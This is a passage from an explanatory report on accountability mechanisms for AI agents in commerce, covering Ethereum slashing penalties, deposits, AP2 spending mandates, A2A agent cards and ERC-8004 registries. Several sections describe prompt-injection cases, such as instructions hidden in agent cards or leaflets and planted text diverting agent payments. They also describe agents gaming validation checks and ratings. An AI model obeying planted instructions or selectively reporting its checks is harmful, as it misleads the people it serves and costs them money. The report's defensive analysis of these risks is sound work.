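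Because of the multiplier of 3, guilty stakers lose everything when they hold a third of all deposits, since 3*S*/*T* then equals 1. With 38.6 million ETH staked, reversing a final block would cost the attackers about 12.9 million ETH.

An operator also gains no advantage under the formula by spreading its money over many names, because *S* is the sum of all slashed deposits, whoever owns them. An operator that causes all the slashing in a window loses 3*S*²/*T* in total, so doubling the slashed amount quadruples the loss. If the slashed deposits were 1% of the total, the operator would lose about 11,600 ETH, and at 2% it would lose about 46,300 ETH.

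The formula's drawback is that it infers a connection between faults from timing alone. A person who runs one machine at home and makes an unrelated mistake in the same two weeks as a large operator pays the large operator's rate. An attacker could also reduce the penalty by spacing its contradictory votes more than 18 days apart, but votes that far apart could hardly add up to an attack on the ledger.

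### The penalty for absence

A staker that goes offline casts no conflicting votes, so Ethereum doesn't slash it. Normally it loses its rewards and pays a small penalty. But if stakers with more than a third of the deposits go offline, the others can no longer gather two-thirds of the vote, and no new block becomes final.

After about half an hour without a final block, a further penalty called the inactivity leak begins. It takes money from offline stakers, and the total taken grows roughly with the square of the time elapsed. As their deposits shrink, the stakers still voting hold a larger share of the total stake. Once that share reaches two-thirds, blocks can become final again, even if the offline stakers never return.

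### Slashing in practice

Nearly all the stakers that Ethereum has slashed were trying to be reliable. As far as Edgington could determine, every slashing but one happened because an operator ran the same signing keys on two machines. An operator may set up a second machine to take over if the first fails. If both run at once, they can sign different votes in the same epoch, and those votes are the evidence for slashing the operator. The exception was a proposer that attacked a relay, a service that passes ready-made blocks to proposers.

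In May 2023, Ethereum slashed three stakers with registration numbers 48607 to 48609. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems*, incident reports by the developers of a program that many stakers run, attributes this to probable operator error, either while switching programs or during a risky handover to a backup machine. At the rate then in force, each staker would have lost 1 ETH immediately. Today each would lose 0.0078 ETH initially, plus a correlation penalty of about 0.0002 ETH because three deposits were slashed together.

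### One program, many stakers

Stakers can choose among several programs, called clients, that follow the same rules but come from different teams. A bug in one client affects, at the same time, everyone who runs it, whoever they are and however large their deposits.

On 11 and 12 May 2023, some clients received a flood of votes that referred to old blocks. Prysm and another client, Teku, tried to reconstruct the past state of the ledger to verify each vote, and the work overwhelmed them. The share of stakers voting fell to about 40% on the first day and 30.7% on the second. Blocks stopped becoming final for four epochs on the first day and nine on the second. The second gap was long enough to start the inactivity leak.

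Prysm's developers estimate that the leak cost the absent stakers 28 ETH and that missed income came to 55 ETH or more. Together, these losses averaged less than 0.00015 ETH across all stakers. The three operator errors of the same week cost the owners affected more than 6,000 times as much per staker, although they did no visible harm to the network. But losses grow quickly as a leak continues. The developers assumed that 65% of 560,000 stakers were offline for eight epochs. On that assumption, a leak 100 times as long, lasting three and a half days, would have cost each offline staker more than half an ETH.

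A similar fault occurred on 4 December 2025, just after the Fusaka upgrade. Nearly all machines running Prysm slowed down or stopped responding when they received votes from stakers that had fallen behind. Prysm again rebuilt old states to verify these votes, and some machines tried to rebuild the same state over 700 times at once. The bug had been on test networks for a month, but nothing there had triggered it.

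The disruption lasted 42 epochs, or about four and a half hours. Of 1,344 expected blocks, 248 were missing, and the share of stakers voting fell to 75%. Stakers missed out on about 382 ETH in rewards. Prysm's developers recommended an existing setting, and most users who switched it on reported immediate relief. Ethereum's *Post Fusaka issues summary* confirms that the fix needed no new release.

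Blocks kept becoming final throughout because fewer than a third of the stakers were absent. The affected machines had failed to sign messages but had not signed contradictory ones, so the correlation penalty did not apply. That penalty covers many stakers signing contradictory messages together, whereas the client bugs that have struck many stakers at once caused them to stop signing.

More such weaknesses probably remain. According to CoinTurk's *Ethereum Foundation, uzaktan tetiklenebilen doğrulayıcı açığını kapattı*, the Ethereum Foundation used a group of AI agents to search the network software for flaws in 2026. The agents found one that would have let an outsider crash a staker's machine, which would then have stayed offline until someone restarted it. The foundation has fixed the flaw. Its researchers spent most of their time separating real flaws from false ones that the agents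 described just as convincingly.

### The case for different clients

Prysm's developers credit client diversity, the use of several independent clients, with sparing Ethereum's users any noticeable harm in December 2025. The effect of a bug in one client depends on how much of the stake uses that client. If the share is below one third, the other clients can still make blocks final. If it is above one third and the client stops working, no new blocks become final. If it is above two thirds and the client wrongly accepts an invalid block, it could make that block final by itself.

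If stakers on such a client made an invalid checkpoint final while the others continued on a correct chain, they would have to vote from an older checkpoint to a newer one to join the correct chain. That vote could surround votes they had already cast on the invalid chain. Ethereum would then slash them, and because they hold more than a third of the deposits, the correlation penalty would take their whole stake. If they stayed away, they would lose money through the leak. They could suffer either loss even if they had run a popular program exactly as its makers advised.

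This gives a staker a financial reason to choose a less common client, but the evidence suggests it is not strong enough. According to figures that Prysm's developers cite, the client Lighthouse may have held more than 56% of the network after the December fault. Some stakers seem to have left the client that had just failed for Lighthouse, which was already the most popular. That is a sensible way for one staker to avoid the last bug, but it makes any bug in Lighthouse more dangerous for everyone.

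Running different client software doesn't guarantee different behaviour either. In May 2023 Prysm ran on only about a third of the network, yet more than two-thirds of stakers stopped voting at the worst moment, partly because other clients had the same weakness. Lighthouse kept working because its developers had chosen to drop the old votes. Prysm's developers admit that this worked better on the day, but say it could have caused trouble if the network had split into rival chains, because the old votes would then have carried useful information.

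Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed in 2024 that missed votes should also cost more when many stakers miss them together. This anti-correlation penalty would rise, up to a limit, with the number of absences in that turn relative to the recent average. In December 2025 absences rose from under 5% to 25%, so under this proposal each missed vote would at first have cost several times the usual amount. Large operators that keep thousands of stakers in one data centre would pay more for a power cut than people with single machines at home, whose failures tend to happen at different times. The penalty would also apply to stakers who lost their connection through no fault of their own.

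The proposal has not become part of the rules, and it is not among the features listed in *Gloas*, the draft specification for Ethereum's next upgrade. The draft does address another effect of joint faults. Under the current rules, a slashed staker can still get a turn to propose a block, which the others must then reject, so a mass slashing could leave many turns empty. The new rules would exclude slashed stakers from selection. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported in November that developers had not yet set a date for the upgrade on the main network.

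### How expensive an attack can be made

The loss of 12.9 million ETH deters an attacker only if Ethereum can collect it. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024), Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden studied whether any open ledger can make an attack expensive for the attacker without destroying the value of honest participants' holdings. They proved that no protocol can guarantee this if the attacker has a third or more of the resources and the network can delay messages for an unknown length of time. If messages always arrive within a known time, a proof-of-stake protocol can guarantee it against an attacker with less than two-thirds of the stake.

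Whether Ethereum can punish an attacker depends on how soon the evidence arrives. Two groups of users may each have a different version of the ledger that looks final, and until they can compare the two, nobody can show that the same stakers signed both. If the attacker has withdrawn its stake by then, Ethereum can no longer take it.

Ethereum addresses this by making stakers leave slowly. Under the Electra rules, at most 256 ETH can join the exit queue per epoch, so stakers with a third of all deposits would need more than seven months to get out, and they would all escape punishment only if the evidence stayed hidden that long. The draft rules for the next upgrade raise the limit in proportion to the total stake, which would cut the seven months to about seven weeks. Honest stakers would get their money back sooner, but there would be less time to catch a large attacker.

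Buterin has also long defended a remedy outside the protocol. After an attack, users could agree to continue with a copy of the ledger without the attackers' deposits. This might work after an obvious attack on a ledger with many watchful users. But it depends on people agreeing about who was at fault, which the automatic rules were meant to make unnecessary.

### A deposit behind an agent's promise

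An agent that sells phones could post a deposit in the same way. If it gains *g* by cheating, and *p* is the chance that someone detects the fraud and proves it, a deposit *D* deters the fraud when

*g* < *p* × *D*.

Suppose the seller's agent could take $200 and send nothing. A $500 deposit is enough to deter this if the buyer can prove the fraud half the time, because the expected loss is $250. If the chance of proof is 30%, the expected loss falls to $150 and the fraud becomes profitable. At 10%, the deposit would have to exceed $2,000, ten times the price of the phone. Halving the chance of proof doubles the deposit needed, so stake depends on robust detection of misbehaviour, which Hu and Rong list as a requirement.

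Large deposits also hurt honest agents by tying up their money and making a wrong verdict more costly. If a judge wrongly finds against an honest seller in 1% of deals, a $2,000 deposit costs that seller $20 per deal on average, which may be more than its profit on the phone. Ethereum largely avoids this problem because a pair of conflicting signatures leaves little to judge.

Some faults in a market for agents could be just as easy to prove. In the simulated market described earlier, a seller promised one tablet to two buyers. If the seller had signed both promises and each gave the tablet's serial number, together they would prove the fault, much like two blocks proposed for the same turn. The buyers, or someone acting for them, would still have to find each other and compare the promises.

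No signature can show whether a phone described as "like new" has a scratch, so someone has to look at it or at photographs and decide. One option is to pay other agents to judge and require them to post deposits too. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a standard of this kind, ERC-8033, in which a council of agents submits hidden answers and reveals them afterwards. The deposits give the judges a reason to be careful, but someone must still decide which judges were wrong.

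A deposit large enough to deter cheating may be far smaller than the victim's loss, because the deterrence condition depends on the cheat's gain. An agent might earn $50 by selling a customer's records and cause $10,000 of damage. If the chance of proving the sale is 20%, a $500 deposit is enough to deter it, because the expected penalty is $100. If the agent leaks the records by mistake, there is no decision to deter, and the deposit covers only a twentieth of the damage. On Ethereum, the victims would receive none of the deposit, because the protocol destroys the money it takes from slashed stakers.

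A deposit that looks sufficient to each buyer can also be much too small for all of them together. Ten buyers may each see that a seller has $500 at stake and consider a $200 purchase safe. If the seller cheats all ten, it takes $2,000 and loses at most $500. The draft rules in *Gloas* prevent this problem among builders, who assemble blocks and bid for a place in the chain. A new bid counts only if the builder's balance, minus the payments it already owes, covers the bid. A market could likewise reserve part of a seller's deposit for each open deal, as long as all the deals pass through one ledger.

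A seller can weaken the threat further by splitting its business across identities. It could keep its main deposit under a clean name and commit its frauds under another that has only the minimum at stake, then start again with a new name when that deposit is gone. The minimum therefore has to be large enough to deter a fraud by itself. If the rule is lenient towards first offenders, ten names with one offence each would be punished less than one name with ten. Ethereum's correlation penalty avoids this by adding up the faults across all names, but it can do so only because the ledger records every proven fault in one place.

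Some attackers will accept the loss. A competitor might sacrifice a $500 deposit to ruin a rival's busiest sales day, and the market's records would not show what it gained. With prompt injection, a stranger who takes over a seller's agent through a planted instruction keeps the proceeds, while the agent's principal loses the deposit. A larger deposit would give the principal more reason to protect the agent but would not deter the stranger. Hu and Rong suggest that agents would "think twice" with a large stake to lose, but this assumes that the agent takes the deposit into account and that whoever controls the agent would bear the loss.

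Insurance pools, which Hu and Rong mention as a supplement to stake, can cover losses larger than a single deposit. If 100 sellers each pay $20 into a pool, it can refund ten buyers who have each lost $200. That is more than enough if one or two sellers fail in a month. If all 100 run on the same language model and fail on the same day, the buyers lose $20,000 and the pool can repay only a tenth of it. A market could add a correlation penalty to give owners a reason to choose less common models, but most of those failures would be misread messages and missed deliveries, and someone would have to prove each one before any penalty applied.

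## Constraint: spending limits in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, puts spending limits on agents that shop for people. If an agent cannot pay more than $200, neither can an attacker who takes it over. A deposit deters fraud only if whoever controls the agent would mind losing the money, but a spending limit works either way.

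### The card that describes an agent

An agent has to find a seller before it can pay one. A2A uses an AgentCard for this, a small file at a fixed address on the agent owner's website. According to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the card lists who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Other agents learn nothing about its model, memory or plans.

Nothing in A2A checks whether a seller's description of itself is accurate. A seller's card may list phone sales as a skill, but a skill is only a name with some tags and examples. The project's test tools check the format of cards and messages, which a dishonest seller can get right.

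The owner can sign the card so that others can detect later changes. Ghumare warns that a signature protects the card's integrity but doesn't show whether the organisation behind the key should be given the work. In one known attack, an impostor copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that customers send their requests to the impostor. In another, an attacker hides instructions in the card's description, where a customer's language model will read them. A customer's agent therefore still needs another way to know whom it is dealing with, such as the on-chain identity registries that some developers have built.

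Version 1.0 of A2A appeared in March 2026, and in August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also looks after several related standards. Ghumare counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A, but API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found only 65 organisations with a published card in August. A program that followed the standard could read only ten of those cards.

### From Google to the FIDO Alliance

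A2A leaves payment to other protocols, and AP2 is one of them. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the announcement to 28 April 2026. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing the payment standards.

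At the same time, Google released version 0.2, which lets an agent buy things while its user is away. Few people can use it yet. In July 2026, Lumar's *AP2*, a page of guidance for website owners, described adoption as "early pilots" and the trend as flat. The case for AP2 therefore still depends on its design, as there is little experience of its use.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user wants a limited-edition pair of trainers and does not want to wait at a screen until the shop releases them. This example combines two samples from the protocol's documents. The trainers come from AP2's *Agent Authorization*, and the limits come from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, where the agent has an hour to spend up to $200 at one named shop and pays $199.

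The agent first drafts the limits from the user's request. It passes the draft to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on fixed code with no language model. The screen might be part of the user's wallet app. It shows the limits: one pair of these trainers in size 9, from this shop, for no more than $200, within the next hour. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint.

The trusted surface then signs two digital documents called mandates. The checkout mandate states what the agent may buy and where, and the payment mandate states how much it may pay, to whom and by what means. Both are "open" at this stage because they set limits without naming a final purchase. Each also contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copied the mandates could not use them without the matching secret key, which the agent's software holds.

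The user can now leave. When the trainers go on sale, the agent fills a cart, and the shop sends back a signed statement of the item and price. The agent's software writes and signs a "closed" version of each mandate for that exact purchase. The closed mandates include a hash, a short code computed from the text of the shop's statement. If anyone altered the price, the hash would no longer match.

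In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the agent next sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the service that keeps the user's card, often a digital wallet. If the payment fits the limits, the provider issues a token, a code that can pay only for this checkout. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which starts the payment. Signed receipts then go back to the agent and the provider.

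| Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|
| Wallet, and sometimes the card network | The signatures, and whether the amount, the shop and the date fit the payment mandate |
| Shop | Whether the cart is the one it signed, and whether the item fits the checkout mandate |
| Shop's payment processor | Whether the token belongs to this checkout |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets a shop use a language model to talk to customers but requires the shop to run these checks in fixed code. If a mandate contains a limit that the checker does not recognise, the check fails, and the shop or the wallet can ask the user to come back and approve the purchase. A user who is present from the start skips the open mandates and signs the final purchase directly.

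### Why the agent never needs the card number

In the sample, the agent sees only a label for the card with its last four digits. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that specialised parties handle the sensitive card data and shopping agents have no access to it. This matters because a planted instruction might get a shopping agent to reveal anything it holds. A thief could use a stolen card number at many shops, but a stolen token is much less useful because the payment processor has to refuse it for any other checkout.

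The separation is weaker when the company that supplies the agent also stores the user's cards, which AP2's *Implementation Considerations* allows. The language model still does not need access to the cards, but that company alone is then responsible for withholding them.

### Four ways to limit a program

AP2 applies some older ideas from computer security. The most general is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. A card number with a $5,000 credit limit lets its holder spend up to $5,000 at any shop that accepts it, whereas the mandate for the trainers allows one purchase of one product for $200 and expires in an hour.

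Isolated execution limits what a program can reach while it runs. A developer can run an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with access to only a few listed files and websites. The agent then cannot open the user's e-mail or saved passwords, even if it reads instructions on a web page to do so. A mandate does not restrict this access, because it covers only purchases.

The $200 cap in the sample applies to each payment, so a user who wants a regular purchase needs further limits. If the mandate also sets a rate limit of one payment a month for up to 12 months, the agent could spend $2,400 in total. Adding a budget of $1,000 would stop it after five payments of $200, but whoever enforces the budget must know about all earlier payments. If the user allowed payment from two wallets that kept separate records, each might let the agent spend the full $1,000.

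The last idea is to separate the model that plans a purchase from the program that signs it. A language model is good at comparing trainers, but a stranger's text can influence it, so the model can propose a purchase while a small piece of fixed code holds the signing key. The code checks the proposal against the mandate, then signs it or refuses. An instruction planted in a product description may change what the model proposes, but not how the code checks it. AP2 suggests this arrangement for the agent's key but does not require it.

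### What a limit guarantees

The limit, if it holds, does not depend on the agent's intentions. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and it tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. The user does not have to predict whether the agent will misread a price or obey a planted instruction, because neither can produce a valid payment of $201.

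In the simulated market with restaurants and contractors, planted instructions diverted payments. A list of permitted shops would have blocked those payments, unless the manipulating business was on the list. If the list included several shops, planted text could still determine which of them got the money.

The guarantee depends on several parties acting correctly. The agent drafts the limits itself, so if it misunderstands the request, the user has to notice the mistake on the approval screen. That screen, called the trusted surface, must show what it signs. In the simpler of AP2's two arrangements, the company that supplies the agent also runs the screen and signs on the user's behalf, so shops and wallets have to trust that company. *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a security review from the Cloud Security Alliance, lists forged mandates and the coercion of agents among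 the weaknesses and recommends protecting the signing keys with hardware.

An attacker who controls the agent could also use one mandate repeatedly. Suppose the attacker signs five purchases at $199 each, all under the mandate for a single pair of trainers. Each payment is below $200, but together they total $995. The rules forbid an agent to present a mandate again unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed, but this rule applies to the agent's own software, which the attacker controls. Under AP2, wallets, card networks and payment processors "MAY" reject the overlapping purchases, which in technical standards means that rejection is optional. The user's loss stays below $200 only if at least one of them rejects the extra purchases.

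### Permitted but wrong

A purchase can satisfy every limit and still be a bad one. The agent might pay $199 for trainers that another shop sells for $150. A seller could list a scratched phone as "like new" and sign an accurate statement of its price, and all the checks would pass. Spending limits also don't stop an agent from giving the user's home address to a shop that doesn't need it.

A mandate proves that somebody authorised a purchase within certain limits, but not that the purchase was wise or that the user thought carefully before approving it. If the user complains that the agent bought the wrong shoes, the mandates and receipts together can show what the user approved and what the shop agreed to sell. AP2 leaves others to decide who should bear the loss.

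Tighter limits allow fewer bad purchases, but they also block good ones. If delivery brings the price of the trainers to $204, the agent cannot buy them, even though the user would have paid the extra $4. A user who finds this annoying may set the next cap at $500. The protection people get will depend partly on how high they set their limits, and the early pilots have produced little evidence about that.

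### Ten thousand valid purchases

AP2's documentation gives two examples of tasks that people might leave to an agent: buying shoes when the price drops below a set figure, and buying concert tickets as soon as they become available. In both cases the agent waits for a public signal, and all the other agents waiting for that signal can receive it at the same moment.

Suppose 10,000 people have each approved a $200 mandate for the same trainers, and the shop cuts the price from $230 to $200. Within five minutes, all 10,000 agents place an order. The orders total $2 million and arrive at more than 30 a second. Every agent has stayed within its mandate. Each wallet processes a valid payment of $200, and the shop finds that each order matches what a user approved. None of the checks covers how many other agents are buying.

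If the shop has 1,000 pairs, nine in ten agents get nothing. This is a nuisance when the product is trainers, but if it were room heaters on the day before a cold spell, the same rush could leave homes without heating, most likely those of people with no agent to buy for them.

The signal could also be false. Suppose the mandates let the agents decide when to buy, and someone publishes a fake report that the manufacturer is about to stop production. All 10,000 agents might then pay $200 for trainers that sell for $120 the following week. Each user would lose $80, or $800,000 in total. Checking the shop more carefully would not help, because the shop is honest.

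Short-lived mandates could make such a rush worse. AP2 recommends them because a mandate that expires within an hour gives a thief little time to misuse it. But if thousands of users approve one-hour mandates on the morning of a sale, their agents have to buy within roughly the same hour.

### Limits add up

Even so, hard limits do restrict what the whole group can do. If each agent *i* can spend at most *L*ᵢ, then *n* agents together can spend at most

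*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ.

If 10,000 agents each have a $200 limit, together they can spend at most $2 million. This maximum holds even if the agents don't act independently, for example because they all run on the same model and believe the same fake report, or because one attacker controls them all. It does require that nobody can use a mandate twice.

An estimate based on past behaviour gives no such assurance. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of wasting its $200, making the average loss for the whole group $20,000. If the agents fail independently, about 100 of them will fail, and the loss will almost certainly be between $14,000 and $26,000. If they all fail together, the loss is zero 99 times in 100 and $2 million the other time. The failure rate alone is therefore not enough to decide how much an insurance pool like the one described earlier needs to hold, but the spending limits show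 that $2 million is enough.

The maximum total spending grows with the number of mandates. A million agents with the same $200 limit could spend $200 million, although no individual user would risk more than before. If an attacker could use each mandate five times, the maximum for the original 10,000 agents would rise from $2 million to $10 million. These totals also leave out harm to other people, such as the households that could not buy a heater.

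Above all, the limits do not control when the agents spend or what they buy. Hardly anyone would notice if they spread $2 million over a year and thousands of products, but the same amount spent on one product in five minutes would empty the shop. The shop could slow the rush by accepting only 20 orders a minute, which would stretch 10,000 orders over more than eight hours. But if the mandates also allowed other shops, the agents could order from those instead. Only a limit on the whole market, like a trading halt on a stock exchange, would then slow them all down.

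## Combining mechanisms: the ERC-8004 agent registries

A spending limit caps what a buyer's agent can lose but doesn't help it choose a seller. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a shared place to publish evidence about agents, so that strangers can find one another and decide whether to deal. It defines three registries, for identity, reputation and validation. Each is a smart contract, a program on a public ledger that anyone can call and that follows fixed rules. The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on two similar ledgers, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later.

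### What the three registries store

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file. The file contains the agent's name and description, the addresses where other agents can reach it, and the kinds of evidence it can offer. The number is also a token that the owner can sell. Feedback stays attached to the number, so a buyer also gets the agent's record, even if they then run entirely different software under that number.

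The reputation registry stores ratings. An earlier version of the standard on Ethereum's website limited scores to between 0 and 100 and let a client rate an agent only with that agent's signed permission, which the agent could have withheld from an unhappy client. According to Xiong and colleagues, the contract now in use has neither rule. It accepts almost any number, with tags for what it measures, and the client can link to a file with details such as proof of payment. Anyone except the agent's owner and operators can submit a rating, including people who have never hired the agent.

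The validation registry records checks on an agent's work. The agent's owner or operator files a request that names a checker and links to the job's inputs and outputs. Only that checker can respond, with a score from 0 (fail) to 100 (pass). The standard lets whoever runs the checking service set the checker's fee and any penalty for a wrong answer.

| Registry | Main contents | Who can write to it |
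|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent's number, owner and link to its file | Anyone can register an agent; the owner or an operator can edit its entry |
| Reputation | Ratings, tags and withdrawals | Any address except the rated agent's owner and operators |
| Validation | Requests for checks and the answers | The agent's owner or operator requests; the named checker answers |

Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry on the three main networks as of 13 May 2026. Alchemy, a company that sells blockchain tools, says developers withdrew the registry to rework it with specialists in secure hardware. For now, clients who want a check have to arrange it with a particular provider.

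### One job, from search to check

Suppose a shop's agent needs a Spanish translation of the safety leaflet for a battery charger. It offers $5 for a translation by Qwen2.5-32B, a language model that anyone can download.

The shop's agent finds a translation agent in the identity registry and reads its file. It then asks the reputation registry for the translator's average score. The registry averages ratings only from the reviewers listed in the request, so the shop's agent must first decide whose ratings to count. EigenTrust's designers made the same choice when they appointed pre-trusted peers.

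The two agents agree on the job over A2A, and the translator sends back a Spanish leaflet. Payment goes through a separate protocol such as x402, which attaches payments to ordinary web requests. The shop's agent can then submit a rating of 90 with the tag "quality" and a link to the payment record.

If the shop's agent also wants a check, it cannot file the request itself under the published rules. It has to make the check a condition of payment and insist on a checker it trusts, because the translator could otherwise name an accomplice. The translator could also request checks only on the jobs it is sure of. If it completes 1,000 jobs and requests checks on ten, the registry will show ten checks with an average score of 100 and no trace of the other 990 jobs.

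The standard leaves the method of checking open but mentions three technical options: rerunning the job, a cryptographic proof, and attestation by secure hardware.

### Running the job again

A checker can run Qwen2.5-32B on the same leaflet and compare the result with the translator's. A match is good evidence that the translator used the promised model. The checker posts a deposit, which it loses if someone proves its answer wrong.

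Honest runs do not always match, however. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer objected that a second run would never reproduce the first, which would make the ratings look flawed. This overstates a real problem. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that rounding varies with the software and with how a machine groups its requests. A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words), and one different token can change all the later ones. The parties therefore have to fix the exact arithmetic and any random choices in advance. If they tolerate small differences instead, some cheating could go undetected.

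When two checkers disagree about a computation, a smart contract on the ledger can recheck the one disputed step instead of repeating the whole computation. To find that step, the checkers compare their results at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they first diverge, and so on. For a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds. A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion described software that connects such a dispute system to the validation registry and also records the outcome as feedback.

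Each extra run costs about as much as the original. Solberg's measurements imply about 0.15 cents of computing time for 4,096 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B, so three checkers would add less than half a cent, plus their fees. The client has to trust that at least one checker is honest and does the work. A lazy checker can answer 100 every time and keep its deposit unless somebody else repeats the job. The checkers also see the document, which is a problem if it is confidential.

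### Proving the computation

With a cryptographic proof, the client doesn't need to rerun the model or rely on other agents. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it. The commitment is a short fingerprint that the provider cannot later match to different weights. The provider then runs the model and expresses every step as an equation. Solberg's system, Sable, uses only whole numbers, so that rounding is exact.

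The client could not check billions of equations one by one. Most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds, so a million terms take about 20. In each round the provider sends a polynomial, a formula such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1, and must justify its value at a random *x*. A false sum forces the provider to send a false polynomial at some point, and two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at most at *d* values of *x*. Sable draws *x* from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a false polynomial has almost no chance of passing. A hash function supplies the random values, so the provider can produce the whole proof without waiting for the client.

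If the proof also reveals nothing about private data, such as the weights of a secret model, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

Proofs used to be impractically slow for language models. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take 18 days. The estimate multiplied the number of tokens by the 803 seconds that a system called zkLLM needed for one pass through the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that recent systems prove a whole answer at once. Sable does this, and Solberg reports that one GPU proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. The proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself, but its cost would add little more than 1% to the price of a $5 translation.

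Sable has other drawbacks. Its proof for 4,096 tokens is about 140 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The provider also has to serve the whole-number version of the model, which scored 81.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge either, so they suit models whose weights are already public.

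FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with Sable, does hide the weights. It works on a model with about 400 billion parameters, and its proofs take up about 19 megabytes. But by default each proof covers only one token, and a provider can cut a reply short without making the proof invalid. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation, in which the provider reveals only the values along a path through the network. The client can check these values in about 12 milliseconds but could miss a small change elsewhere in the network.

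The client still has to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof. It must also confirm that the proof is for its own leaflet and that the commitment belongs to Qwen2.5-32B. That model's weights are public, so anyone can compute the commitment from them and compare it with Sable's.

### Attestation by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that keeps a program and its data isolated from the machine's owner. The hardware computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer controls, producing a statement called an attestation. The client compares the hash with that of the software it expects. If they match, the attestation shows that this software was running on a genuine chip.

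The program runs at nearly normal speed if the operator sets it up well. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) gives an overhead of about 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that output on the same type of GPU fell by 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another. For Nvidia's newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Confidential.ai, 2026) reports a loss of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. Even a 40% loss would add only about a tenth of a cent to the computing cost of the translation.

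A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion warned that verifying an attestation on the ledger could easily exceed the ledger's limit on computation, and recommended verifying attestations in batches off the ledger.

The client has to trust the manufacturer and the isolation of the protected environment. Hu and Rong list supply-chain tampering and side channels, such as patterns in timing or power use that leak secrets, as ways it can fail. The client also needs to know what the attested software does, because a hash only identifies a program.

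| Check | What it establishes | Added computing cost for 4,096 tokens | What the client must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the job again | A checker got the same output | About 0.15 cents per checker | At least one honest, diligent checker |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed model produced this output | 6.4 cents with Sable | The cryptography and the checking program |
| Secure hardware | The stated software ran on a genuine chip | A tenth of a cent or less | The manufacturer and the isolation |

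### Correct computation, wrong result

Hu and Rong write that "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment". If the leaflet told users not to leave the battery charging overnight and the model dropped the "not", an exact rerun would reproduce the mistake, the proof would be valid and the attestation would be genuine. All three checks would also pass if someone had hidden an instruction in the leaflet and the model had obeyed it, because reading and following that text is part of the computation.

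The shop needs another agent or a person who reads Spanish to review the translation and find the missing "not". An agent that runs the same model as the translator may miss the same error.

### Who uses the registries

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three ledgers up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
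| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Of the 173,473 registered agents, only about 12,000, or 7%, had a valid file that offered a service. On Ethereum, 53% had no file at all. Ownership there looks very concentrated, with 1% of wallets holding 58.5% of the agents, but this is partly because platforms register agents for their users. On Base, an account linked to one such platform, Nookplot, passed on 6,909 of the 6,975 identities it received.

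The ratings are hard to interpret because the registry sets no scale. Reviewers have entered scores out of 5, scores out of 100 and revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4, yet a quarter were 86 or higher, apparently because reviewers used different scales under the same tag.

A plain average of all ratings is also very easy to manipulate. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating of

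(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *τ*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. A reader can ignore numbers outside the range from 0 to 100, as Quicknode does in its online explorer of the registries. An attacker can still submit ratings of 100, and for the median agent one of these was enough to lift the average above 90. On Base it would have cost about a quarter of a cent. The median agent there had received 70 cents in payments, among those whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace.

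A reader that counts only reviews from reviewers it already trusts is much less exposed to fake reviews. The standard's designers recommend this and expect other services to rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues report that no such services exist yet.

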